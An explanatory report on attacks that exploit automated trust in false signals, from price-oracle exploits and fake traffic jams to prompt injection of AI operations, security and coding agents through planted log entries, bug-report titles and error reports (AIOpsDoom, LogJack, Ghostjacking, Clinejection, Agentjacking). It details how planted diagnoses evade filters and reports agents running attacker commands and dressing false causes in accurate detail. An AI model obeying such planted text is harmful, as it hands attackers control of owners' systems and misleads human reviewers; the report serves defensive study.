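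Early reports put the amount borrowed at 75 million dollars. Bitquery (2026), which analyses blockchain records, added up the transfers and found a total of 120.4 million. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) gives the same figure, citing Cronos. The operators of Cronos stopped the blockchain and restored it to its state before the attack. This recovered all but 9.2 million dollars, but it also erased nearly two hours of transactions by people who had nothing to do with Tectonic.

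The next month, an attacker did much the same to Nostra, a lender on the Starknet blockchain. According to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), the attacker set up a thin trading pool that led Nostra's oracle to overvalue a token by a factor of about 8,300. By one estimate, collateral worth $421 secured a loan of about $3.5 million. The company that supplied the oracle says it had warned Nostra that this price feed was high-risk.

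Annual totals are hard to give because the firms that count these attacks define them differently. AMBCrypto's *Crypto price manipulation hits $42M in 2025 as Popcat exposes DeFi vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a count by the security firm CertiK of 51 incidents and 42 million dollars for 2025, up to about November. TRM Labs ranks the May 2025 attack on the exchange Cetus and the 2022 attack on Mango Markets as larger than the one on Tectonic. The Cetus loss alone must therefore have exceeded CertiK's total, so CertiK must have put that attack in another category. The 2025 total could be 42 million dollars or several times that, depending on whether Cetus is counted.

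Quantstamp's *July Security Beat* reports losses of 135.87 million dollars from eleven incidents in August 2026 alone, 53 per cent of all cryptocurrency losses that month. Tectonic probably accounted for most of this, and the rollback reversed most of Tectonic's loss. The amount borrowed can overstate the harm in other cases too. According to Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026), an attacker borrowed about 14.9 million dollars from the lender Venus in March against an overvalued token, but Venus was short by only a little over 2 million after the collateral was sold.

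These sums are small compared with the biggest thefts. Quantstamp estimates that attackers took 6.3 billion dollars from the exchange Binance in about 20 minutes in October 2026.

### A traffic jam in a handcart

Simon Weckert's cart of phones cost far less than a price attack and earned nothing. The signal it manipulated was the location and speed data that phones running Maps send to Google. Google's software can mark a street as congested and recommend other routes without a human checking the street first.

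The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020) reports that the artist, Weckert, walked along several main streets with the phones and made Google Maps show a jam on a major bridge over the Spree. According to Tom's Guide's *99 smartphones create virtual traffic jam in Google Maps hack*, the weakness was that Google could not tell whether the people carrying the phones were in cars. Weckert's video shows the streets turning red on the map while they are almost empty.

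The effect on real drivers is less certain. Digital Trends and the Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award* both say that Maps sent drivers in the area down other streets. The software should do this when it detects a jam, but the red line in the video doesn't show how many cars, if any, were diverted.

It is also unclear whether Google changed anything in response, and a good fix is hard to devise. Ninety-nine cars in a queue would stretch for more than half a kilometre, so software could in principle reject 99 phones that are all in one spot. But a full bus also puts dozens of phones in one spot, and a bus crawling along a street is often a sign of a real jam. A car driving past the cart at normal speed would be better evidence that the jam was fake, but on an empty street there may be no such car for several minutes.

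### Deleting a database by registering as a user

Antivirus software recognises much known malware by signatures, short sequences of bytes that occur in malicious files. When it finds one, it often deletes the file without asking the user. Owners allow this because malware can do its damage before anyone has read the warning.

In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) used that authority to destroy harmless files. EDR (endpoint detection and response) is security software that monitors individual computers. Bar and Cohen work for SafeBreach, which sells tests of security products. By trial and error, they cut a malicious file down to 15 characters that still made Microsoft Defender, the security program built into Windows, delete a file's contents. They then needed a way to put those characters into a file on someone else's computer.

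A browser identifies itself to each site it visits with a line of text, which the web server usually records in its log. A visitor can change this line to anything. Bar and Cohen put a malware signature in the line, the server logged it, and the antivirus program Microsoft Defender deleted the log. Pasquini and colleagues later used the same route to get text to an AI repair program.

Databases are a more serious target. A site that keeps its customers' details in a database stores them in a file on disk. TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases* describes the simplest version of the attack, in which someone registers as a new user and includes the signature in their name. In Bar and Cohen's tests, this kind of attack worked against five widely used database programs, on Windows machines with Defender and on Linux machines with Kaspersky's product. One registration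 could therefore make the security software, acting as a confused deputy, destroy every customer's records.

The attack can also run in the opposite direction. In slides from a later talk, published by Black Hat (2024), a malicious website sends the signature to a visitor's browser. The browser saves the signature, and Defender deletes the file that holds the browsing history.

Other security products reacted differently. AVG and Avast scanned only files with certain extensions, which left attackers fewer targets. Trend Micro's product responded only if the signature came at the beginning of a file, where an outsider's text rarely appears. Products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which use machine learning, were not vulnerable to the method. A fixed signature gives the same result every time, so attackers can perfect the method on their own computer.

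Microsoft released a fix in April 2023 that stopped some versions of the attack, including the remote deletion of databases. Bar and Cohen found that other versions still worked. Microsoft classed these as a moderate problem that it might fix later. By August 2023, Kaspersky had not released a patch, though it said it was planning improvements.

The scanner correctly detects the bytes in the log, but they are harmless there because no computer will run a log as a program. The signature rule doesn't account for that. Exempting every log and database from scanning would prevent these false alarms, but it would also give malware authors a place to hide their code.

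### A discount that nobody offered

*How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2019) studies an attack in which the false signal reaches people first. An attacker sends out fake notices that electricity will be discounted during the hours when demand is already highest. People who believe the notice wait until then to run their appliances, and some forward it to friends. If enough people shift their use to those hours, the extra load causes a blackout.

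The households have standing authority, since they can draw more power whenever they like, but they are not agents in this report's sense. The automatic part of a grid includes protective equipment that disconnects overloaded lines without waiting for a human. This equipment would receive no false information, because the invented discount would produce real demand. If 100,000 households each switched on a two-kilowatt heater at the same time, the grid would have to supply another 200 megawatts.

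Raman and colleagues surveyed people about whether they would act on such a notice and whether they would pass it on. They used the answers to model how the notice would spread through social networks, then simulated the effect on the grid, using Greater London as a case study. They found that the attack could cause blackouts across the city.

This evidence is weaker than that from the other three cases because no one carried out the attack. People who say in a survey that they would move their laundry to eight o'clock might forget, be out that evening, or have no laundry. The survey might also underestimate the response, since people may be more careful when answering a survey than when glancing at a phone. Small errors compound, because overestimating how many people forward the message inflates the number who receive it at every later step. The outcome also depends on how much spare capacity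 the grid has that day and how quickly its operators notice the rise in demand and respond. The study makes a good case that such a blackout is possible, but a much weaker one for any particular estimate of how many people an attacker would have to fool.

No software patch would stop this attack. An electricity company could announce its real discounts only through its own app, and could deny a fake one after hearing about it. Neither measure would reach everyone who got the message from a friend, and the denial might arrive after the peak.

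### What was false, and who could write it

All four attacks use a rule set up in advance and a channel that accepts input from strangers, and none requires a break-in. By contrast, the false news tweet that moved stock markets in 2013 came from a hijacked account. The attacker who stole $23.75 million from the trading platform Ostium in July 2026 used false prices, but first had to compromise the systems that supplied them, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026).

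Only the electricity discount involved a plainly false statement. The price of sUSD, the speed of Weckert's phones and the bytes in the server log would all have passed a check for accuracy, but the owners had drawn the wrong conclusions from them.

The four channels differed in who could manipulate them. Anyone could write the signature into a log with a single web request, and anyone with a list of phone numbers could send a fake discount. Weckert needed 99 phones. Moving a price took more capital than most people had, until flash loans made that capital available to anyone who could write the code. The owner of a lending program who judged its risk by what an attack cost in 2018 would have been badly wrong by 2020, even if the program hadn't changed.

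Only the attacks that manipulated prices paid the attacker directly. Someone who deletes a shop's database or blacks out a city gets no money from the act itself, so capping what the agent can hand over would not deter them.

The fixes differ because a better signal is not always available. bZx could get the price of a widely traded asset from a source that was much harder to manipulate. But so little TONIC was traded anywhere that no oracle could have given Tectonic a price that a determined buyer could not change. Refusing the token as collateral would have been safer.

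## Can an AI agent that repairs computer systems be steered through its error logs?

Antivirus software and lending programs follow fixed rules, so an attacker can trigger only actions that a programmer has already written. An AI agent that repairs computer systems chooses a repair after reading about the problem, so an attacker who influences what it reads has many more actions to choose from, some of them drastic. In the CyberWire interview *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Dario Pasquini says that these agents have administrator-level privileges and can install software or change how a network routes its traffic.

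In several experiments, planted log entries have steered AI repair agents. The success rate ranges from zero to nearly 100 per cent, depending mainly on the model and how the attacker words the entry.

### From alert to repair

An AI operations agent usually starts when a site's telemetry sets off an alert, for example because too many page requests have failed in a minute. Some agents start when a user files a ticket, and others run on a schedule.

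The agent then reads telemetry related to the alert, often over a dozen or more rounds, until it settles on a cause. It reports the cause and recommends a repair. A human may carry out the repair, or the agent may do it by running commands on the affected machine.

*SREGym* (2026), a set of 90 test problems for agents that repair computer systems, grades diagnosis and repair separately. Some problems include brief, minor disturbances that the agent must distinguish from the real cause. Errors created by an attacker are harder to dismiss than these disturbances because they can include an explanation.

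### How AIOpsDoom plants a diagnosis

Pasquini and colleagues posted their study of AIOpsDoom in August 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They assume an attacker who has no special access to the site. The attack only requires the site to have a repair agent and to record something that visitors send. The attacker does not need to know which AI model the site uses or whether a human approves the agent's repairs.

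The attacker first uses ordinary scanning tools to find out what server software the site runs, then chooses a harmful repair that would suit that software. AIOpsDoom then searches the site for places that accept input, such as search boxes and login forms. It sends requests with the attacker's text in one field after another, and also requests pages that do not exist. It tries to cause errors because programmers nearly always log failures, usually with the input that led to them. The tool sends its requests in random order because an agent may read only the latest entries and the attacker cannot tell which requests will be logged. In one run against the social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the attacker's text.

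The attacker plants text that pairs a false cause for the errors with a harmful repair that fits it. The false cause has to match the errors, which is easy because the attacker produces them too. In the tests, the attacker only had to cause more than 100 errors within 60 seconds to set off the alert.

In the run that Pasquini and colleagues describe in detail, the agent checked network errors, dropped data and memory use before it opened the web server's logs and adopted the planted diagnosis. The researchers had installed all their test sites without faults, so a correct diagnosis would have been that somebody was sending bad requests.

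Attackers have long tampered with logs, mostly to hide a break-in by forging extra lines or cutting entries short. Strict formatting can prevent that, but not AIOpsDoom, which leaves the log's format intact and puts its text where a username or page address belongs.

### The results of 180 trials

The researchers used three test sites from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that Pasquini attributes to Microsoft: the social network, an online shop called AstronomyShop and a booking site called HotelReservation. They tried two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, and ran each on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Flash also supervises the agent's workflow and can take past failures into account.

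The attackers tried to steer the agent toward one of three repairs: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a version with a known security hole, or weakening a setting, for instance by switching from encrypted to unencrypted connections. That makes 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each five times. A trial counted as a success if the agent produced the repair the attackers wanted, whether or not it then carried it out.

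The attack succeeded in 90 per cent of trials on average. The agent design made little difference, with success rates of 91 per cent against ReAct and 89 per cent against Flash. The model mattered more, with rates of 96 per cent against GPT-4o and 84 per cent against GPT-4.1. Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant pairing, still produced the attackers' repair in 82.2 per cent of trials. Downgrades worked slightly better than the other two repairs, perhaps because administrators often undo a recent update when something breaks.

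Attacks succeeded most often on the social network, at 97 per cent, followed by the shop at 92 and the hotel site at 82. (A chart of the failed runs implies that the last figure should be slightly lower.) On the hotel site, an outsider could write only to traces, which follow one request through the site's many small programs. These traces recorded only the addresses of requested pages. Web addresses can't contain spaces or most punctuation, so software replaces those characters with codes. This garbled the planted sentence, and the agents often ignored it.

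The attacker faced a different problem on the shop. The site recorded a lot of telemetry that no visitor could influence, so the agent sometimes never saw the planted text. Only about 5.5 entries per 100 requests contained that text, compared with about 22 on the hotel site. The attack still worked better on the shop, which suggests that one readable entry is more effective than several garbled ones.

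The attack can also work without an alert. Pasquini and colleagues tested agents that inspected the system on a schedule, using only the Flash and GPT-4.1 pairing. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs: four of five on the social network, four of five on the shop and three of five on the hotel site. The paper's text and table give different harmful repairs for these runs. Fifteen runs are too few to tell whether agents are any harder to mislead without an alert.

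### Why a diagnosis worked where commands failed

Pasquini recalls in the interview that the team started with standard instruction injections and had almost no success. For a formal comparison in the published study, the researchers took ten such texts from public sources, attached the harmful repair to each and tried them three times on the easiest combination, the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o. They turned off the model's external safeguards so that no filter would block the texts.

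None of the attempts succeeded. In 53.6 per cent of them, the agent attributed the text to a bot or an attacker and proposed countermeasures. In 42.9 per cent, it ignored the text and diagnosed something else. In the rest, it ran out of rounds.

Pasquini and colleagues call their method "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking is when an AI system finds a way to score well on its task without doing what the designers wanted. The CyberWire quotes Pasquini's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects. The robot can put dust back on the floor and collect it again. In the adversarial version, an attacker supplies the shortcut by making the log appear to contain both the cause and the repair that the agent is supposed to find.

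A model can learn to notice a command that conflicts with its task, but a false diagnosis doesn't conflict with the task. It may also be the easiest answer to find. When the researchers gave Flash and GPT-4.1 ordinary faults with no attacker, the agent succeeded in only about half of the runs. In the attacks, it adopted the planted repair far more often than that. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but an agent that often fails to find the real cause is likely to be receptive to a ready-made one.

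Still, the experiment doesn't prove that agents take the planted answer because it saves work. They might treat anything in a log as coming from someone who knows the system. The comparison with standard injections also changed several things at once. Some of the ten standard injections claimed to come from a novelist or a dissatisfied customer, which would look odd in a server log whatever they asked for. And the planted diagnosis also told the agent what to do. How well the text suits the task may therefore matter more than whether it is a statement or a command.

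Much of what the attacker wrote is advice an engineer might give, which helps it get past detectors that look for injections one line at a time. Pasquini and colleagues ran three such detectors on every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the planted diagnoses. DataSentinel, a research system trained against simulated attackers that adapt to it, caught 15 per cent. None of the three raised a false alarm on a clean line.

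### True details in a false report

The agents added accurate information to the attackers' story, which made a bad repair harder for a human reviewer to catch. In the detailed run, the planted text blamed the web server without saying which version was installed. The agent looked up the exact version, named it in its report, and said that this outdated version lacked the necessary support.

A reviewer who checked the version number would find it correct. An outsider might not have been able to discover it, so the report looks like the product of a real investigation. The agent did investigate, but it confirmed only which software was running, not that the software had caused the errors. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* raises the related concern that when an agent investigates intrusions, an analyst may accept fabricated evidence from it because its other findings are well supported.

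The study did not test these reports on human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many would have approved them. A reviewer who traced the explanation back to its log entry would have found it inside a username, but a tired engineer might not check at three in the morning when the site appears to be failing.

### Newer models

The AIOpsDoom figures should be treated with some caution. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and GPT-4.1, the newer one, was already more resistant. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether each repair matched the attackers' aim. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes, but a model that was wrong 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of getting all 20 right. The main tests also assumed a defender unaware of the attack. Every attack failed against AIOpsShield, a filter by the same researchers that removes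 visitors' text from telemetry.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a wider range of models in April 2026. Shah wrote 32 hostile texts and placed them in realistic logs, error reports and build records on Amazon's cloud service. The less obvious ones presented a harmful command as the documented fix for an error and cited the number of an invented company procedure. Shah also included ten harmless texts as a control. Some of these described incidents that had already been resolved, to test whether an agent would repeat the old repair.

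Eight models, acting as debugging agents with permission to investigate and fix problems, read each text five times. The test software intercepted their commands before they could do damage. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model issued the planted command word for word and the percentage in which it issued any dangerous command.

| Model | Planted command, hostile texts | Any dangerous command, hostile texts | Any dangerous command, harmless texts |
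|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4 per cent of trials with hostile texts and in none with harmless texts. Shah attributes these commands to repairs that the model devised itself after reading the planted material, so they would help an attacker only by luck. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as likely to issue a dangerous command after reading a harmless text as after a hostile one, which is a problem for its owner even without an attack.

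GPT-4o is the only model in both studies. Its attack success rate in Shah's test is much lower than the 96 per cent in the AIOpsDoom trials, but Shah counted only exact copies of the planted command, while Pasquini and colleagues counted any equivalent repair. Shah's attacker also did not stage a live incident to match the explanation.

The wording of the planted text also affected whether the attack succeeded. In all five trials, GPT-4o resisted a text that openly announced an override, but it issued the planted command in all five trials of another text that cited an invented procedure. Devstral justified a harmful change to access permissions by saying that the resolution was in the logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one text as suspicious and removed the web address used to send data to the attacker, but still issued the rest of the command.

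Commercial filters did hardly any better than in the earlier study. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 hostile texts and Google's caught none, but both flagged the same texts when Shah submitted them without the log format. Timestamps and error codes apparently made the commands look routine.

When Shah told the agents to report their findings and not to carry out any repairs, Llama's rate fell to 30 per cent and every other model's to below 2 per cent. This instruction is simple and effective for owners who can do without automatic repairs. But Shah measured only the agents' commands, not the advice in their reports. An agent that obeys the instruction could still recommend the attacker's repair to a human, which is what AIOpsDoom was designed to make agents do when a human was in charge.

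Shah's test also has limits. One person wrote all the hostile texts, and the agents could issue any command, which a careful owner would not allow. The makers of several of these models have since released newer ones. Even so, the models differed so much that no single success rate describes AI operations agents in general.

### Agents that triage security alerts

Security teams have a similar use for AI agents. Their monitoring software produces far more alerts than they can investigate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes that most alerts are harmless, but a missed attack may never be looked at again. An agent can gather evidence about each alert and either close it or pass it to a human. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes some agents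 that can also respond by blocking network addresses, stopping programs and quarantining files. In a factory or power station, a wrong response could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

An agent whose job is to read what attackers did will almost certainly read the attacker's text. A single request can contain both the attempted break-in and a note explaining it away. Intruders may often want the agent to do nothing, whereas AIOpsDoom depends on the agent taking action.

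*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether text planted in logs could mislead GPT-4o-mini, a small model, using artificial logs of common attacks. The researchers added text to 120 malicious log entries and asked the model to classify each one. Plain orders to ignore the instructions and call the entry harmless never worked. When the text claimed to come from the security team and said the entry was approved, the model labelled 68 per cent of the attacks harmless. Both kinds of text were meant to produce the same label, so the result fits the idea that planted text succeeds by suiting its surroundings.

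Summaries were even easier to corrupt. When the planted text imitated the end of the log followed by a favourable verdict, 96 per cent of the summaries were misleading. Most of these left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. Few called the event harmless outright, so a program that searched for a false verdict would have missed nearly all of them.

Telling the model that log fields were untrusted data cut the false security-team approvals from 68 to 15 per cent. Also restricting the model to a fixed set of answers did not lower the rate further; it was 33 per cent in that test. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the answers does not stop the model from reading the false claim and giving it weight.

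The researchers also wrote a simple simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that plain orders would hide 92 per cent of attacks, but they hid none from the real model. An owner who tested an agent only with well-known injections could easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the agent was safe.

A larger model does not necessarily detect hostile text in logs. Koutidis and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter model to identify hostile content in 200 log lines, and it caught 25 per cent. The lines contained harmful requests from public test collections, some encoded or disguised, but no plausible false diagnoses, which might have been harder to detect.

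### Attackers inside and outside

In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia, Nakajima (2026) examined agents that look for evidence on a computer after a suspected break-in. An attacker who already controlled the machine hid text in the settings of a scheduled task. The text imitated the end of one record and the start of another, then instructed the agent to report that it had found no threat.

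In Nakajima's 800 trials, the wording of the analyst's request had a large effect on whether models obeyed the hidden text. Three of the four models never obeyed it when the request was detailed, with numbered steps and a fixed answer format, and the fourth did so in 12 per cent of trials. Qwen3-235B obeyed the hidden text every time when asked for a concise evaluation. Nakajima attributes the resistance to the fixed format and objectives. However, restricting the set of answers gave no such protection in Pandey and Bhujang's study, so the numbered steps may explain much of the resistance.

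Earlier research on manipulated telemetry likewise assumed an attacker who already had access to the system. Pasquini and colleagues discuss two examples, both about agents that learn by trial and error to defend a network. Molina-Markham and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker with high privileges, such as someone running a remote-control program on the target machine. Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas (2025) assumed an attacker who had partly taken over the system and could create or alter logs and alerts at will.

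An intruder who has already broken into the system can write whatever record would be most convincing. AIOpsDoom's attacker is an outsider who can only add entries in whatever form the site records them, and this restriction caused a fair number of attempts on the hotel site to fail. But the outsider doesn't have to break in first, and can use the manipulated repair to gain access.

### From test sites to products

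Researchers have got planted text through several commercial products since Schneier on Security posted about AIOpsDoom. A reader commenting on that post had doubted that the attack would work on commercial monitoring platforms, which usually clean up and standardise telemetry before anyone uses it. The objection was reasonable, since the study covered three test sites, but cleaning up the format does not necessarily remove a sentence from a text field.

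Tenable (2025), a security company, used log entries to steer Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for managing cloud systems. An attacker could put text in the target's logs through the line that identifies the browser in a web request, as Bar and Cohen did with their malware signature. When a user asked the assistant about recent activity, it read the entry and acted on the text. The user saw the text only after clicking to open the full log entry. SecurityWeek reports that Google has fixed the weakness.

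LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes log entries that made security agents misreport the details of an attack, hide it or invent events as a distraction. LevelBlue later disclosed that one affected product, which summarised Windows event logs, was Microsoft's. Microsoft had decided that the problem did not need immediate attention.

In August 2026, Tenet Security demonstrated Ghostjacking, an attack that can work even when a firewall correctly blocks the attacker's request. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that the log or alert records the request word for word, and an agent that later reads the record follows the text. According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026), an agent that reviewed such a record from the internet company Cloudflare redirected a site's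 traffic to an address the attacker controlled. A false alert from the monitoring service Datadog led a coding agent to run commands and expose passwords for cloud services.

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that the technique worked nine times out of ten against Anthropic's agent Claude Code, in a set-up that Cloudflare recommends. This is hard to reconcile with the low rates for Claude models in Shah's test, although the tasks, the planted texts and possibly the models were different. Ten attempts are also very few. Tenet sells protection against this kind of attack, so it would be valuable for someone independent to repeat the test.

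PointGuard AI notes that all the Ghostjacking demonstrations took place in a laboratory and that nobody has confirmed an attack on a working business. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attack could look like a routine repair, and the owner might never check the log for the sentence that prompted it.

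## How have coding and web agents been steered by outsiders' reports and comments?

On 17 February 2026, an intruder used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of software from Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant. The intruder seems to have obtained the token through an AI agent that read bug reports from the public, probably with the help of planted text.

Coding agents are useful to an attacker because they can run commands, often on a machine that also stores passwords and has access to a company's code. They also read a lot of text written by strangers, since software projects depend on the public to report bugs, discuss them and propose fixes. Agents that browse the web are similarly exposed to strangers' text in product reviews and comments.

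### Cline's triage agent

Cline develops its assistant on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue", a public bug report or feature request. On 21 December 2025, the company added an AI agent, based on Anthropic's model Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the agent started whenever anyone opened an issue, the issue's title went straight into the agent's instructions, and the agent could run commands.

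Khan, a security researcher, noticed the weakness later that month and tested it on a copy of Cline's project. The test used an issue title that resembled an error message and told the agent to install an extra package before continuing. The agent installed the package in every attempt. Packages can contain a script that runs during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect the attacker's code before it ran.

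Cline had given the triage job few permissions on GitHub, which might have limited the damage. The job could read the project's code but not change it, and the only secret it could directly reach was the key it used to access Claude. But GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share a cache, a store of files that saves them from downloading the same things repeatedly. Every night, another of Cline's jobs used files from this cache to build and publish a test version of the product. An attacker who controlled the triage job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then store altered ones under the same names. The nightly job would then run the altered files with access to the tokens for publishing Cline's software.

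These tokens were for the test version, but they also worked for the main product. Two of the three stores that distribute Cline tie a token to a publisher, not a particular product. On the third, npm, a public registry of software packages, the test and main versions belonged to the same package. Cline later told Khan that production releases had needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. But that rule applied to Cline's own release process, which someone with a stolen token could bypass.

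The triage agent could influence a much more powerful job through the cache. Its list of permissions did not include the cache, so anyone who judged the agent by that list would have thought it fairly safe.

### Five weeks of silence and the wrong token

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan tried to reach Cline three more times, the last on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens.

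The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working tokens for Cline's software. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every token and that users did not need to do anything. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked their work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, the intruder used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. Its code editor extensions, which it distributes separately, were not affected.

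Neither Khan nor Cline says how many installations were affected. Khan's figure of 5 million installs is a milestone that Cline had announced for its product, and indicates how many people a malicious update might have reached. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads of the bad version. Microsoft also noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected, since one person can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too.

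Cline describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk. The harm was small because the intruder chose to install OpenClaw, when the same script could have stolen passwords from every machine it reached.

It is not certain that the intruder got in through the triage agent. Khan found that the nightly job had failed suspiciously between 31 January and 3 February, with signs of a tool Khan had written and released to demonstrate cache attacks. Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but does not claim to know. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief took the token. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* is more definite, concluding that the attacker came across Khan's test before Khan published the findings and then used the triage agent to steal Cline's secrets. If the theft happened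 when the job was failing, it came about a month after Khan's first report, and Cline could have prevented it by acting on that report.

Cline has since abandoned AI triage and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It concludes that giving a language model command access while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", that is, the ability to run commands. The comparison is useful but slightly overstates the attacker's control, because a model might refuse.

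### A false error with its own repair instructions

The title in Khan's test contained an instruction to an agent that had little to do with sorting bug reports. By contrast, Agentjacking, an attack Tenet Security disclosed on 9 June 2026, hides a command in something that looks like part of the agent's job.

Agentjacking exploits a public Sentry key that lets its holder submit error reports but not read them, so Sentry tells customers that they can safely include it in a website's code. The attacker uses the key to submit a false report with a "Resolution" section, formatted like Sentry's own advice, that recommends running a command.

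The false report stays among the real ones until a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetches them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and receives the attacker's text as part of Sentry's response. It then runs the command recommended in that text on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions. In Tenet Security's tests, the command installed a package the company had written for the purpose. Tenet warns that a hostile package could collect keys for cloud services and credentials for private code.

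Asking an agent to look through the error list is an ordinary request, and many developers connected their agent to Sentry for that purpose. The developer has not opened a strange attachment or visited a suspicious site.

### What the 85 per cent measures

Tenet's figure of 2,388 vulnerable organisations counts those with public keys that would accept a false report, whether or not they have a coding agent that reads Sentry. Most are probably small, since only 71 appear on a list of the million most popular websites, according to Daniel Vaughan's (2026) guide for users of the coding agent Codex. But some of the organisations whose agents acted on the false errors are large, including a company worth roughly 250 billion dollars, according to TechSpective (2026).

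The 85 per cent success rate is harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes it as the rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, in tests that confirmed the weakness at over 100 real targets. The Hacker News reports the same rate for a test against over 100 organisations. Neither gives the number of attempts. Tenet says more than 100 agents acted on its errors. An 85 per cent rate would mean about 118 attempts if about 100 agents acted, but only 85 successes if there were 100 attempts.

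It is also unclear what counted as an attempt. A false report does nothing until a developer asks an agent about it, and some reports must have gone unread. The 85 per cent rate therefore probably applies only to reports that an agent read, and multiplying it by 2,388 would not give a sensible estimate of how many organisations an attacker could compromise. But even a much lower rate would be worrying for an attack that requires one web request.

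The rate is also a single average across agents and settings, so it could hide a large difference between agents that ask for approval before every command and those that run commands freely.

### Who should fix it

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June, six days before publishing it. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". According to Vaughan, Sentry left the fix to the companies that make the models and agents.

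Sentry has a good case on incoming reports, since it has to accept them from strangers' browsers and cannot tell a real crash from a well-written fake. Vaughan recommends that companies replace exposed keys and send reports through their own server. A new key in the same web page would be as public as the old one. Using a server would keep the key out of the page, but the server would still have to accept what visitors' browsers sent it.

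The case is weaker for outgoing reports. Sentry also provides the MCP connector that delivers them to agents, and Tenet places the flaw where report intake meets this connector, because anyone can submit text and agents receive it as trusted output. Sentry can tell its own text from text submitted in a report, so it could at least present the two differently, so that a stranger's "Resolution" did not look like Sentry's.

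It is hard to tell how much that would help. Infosecurity Magazine reports that agents ran Tenet's command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. The agents may have treated the advice as Sentry's own and so not applied the warning to it. If so, clearer presentation might have prevented the mistake. Or they may have identified the text as an outsider's and followed it anyway. In that case, only a mark that software enforces, such as an integrity label, would make much difference.

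Tenet also blames the models, which it thinks cannot reliably separate data from instructions. It says nobody can patch this limitation, and concludes that the attack can now be caught only in the agent while it runs. Tenet sells protection for agents, and Riley (2026), in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, reported the company's launch eight days after it published the attack. The conclusion suits Tenet's business, just as Sentry's position suits Sentry's, but it could still be right.

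Neither model makers nor agent makers can easily handle the whole defense against these attacks. An agent's maker can limit which commands it runs, but the agent has to run some to fix a developer's errors. A model's maker can train it to be suspicious of advice in error reports, but genuine reports and documentation are full of commands that developers should run.

The fixes so far are narrow. Sentry added a filter that blocks one specific string from the attack, which an attacker could presumably avoid by rewording. Forkast describes a tool that limits which websites the agents Cursor and Claude Code can contact, requires approval for commands and stops them from reading stored credentials. The tool reduces the damage but does not prevent an agent from treating a false report as true, and it does not cover other agents.

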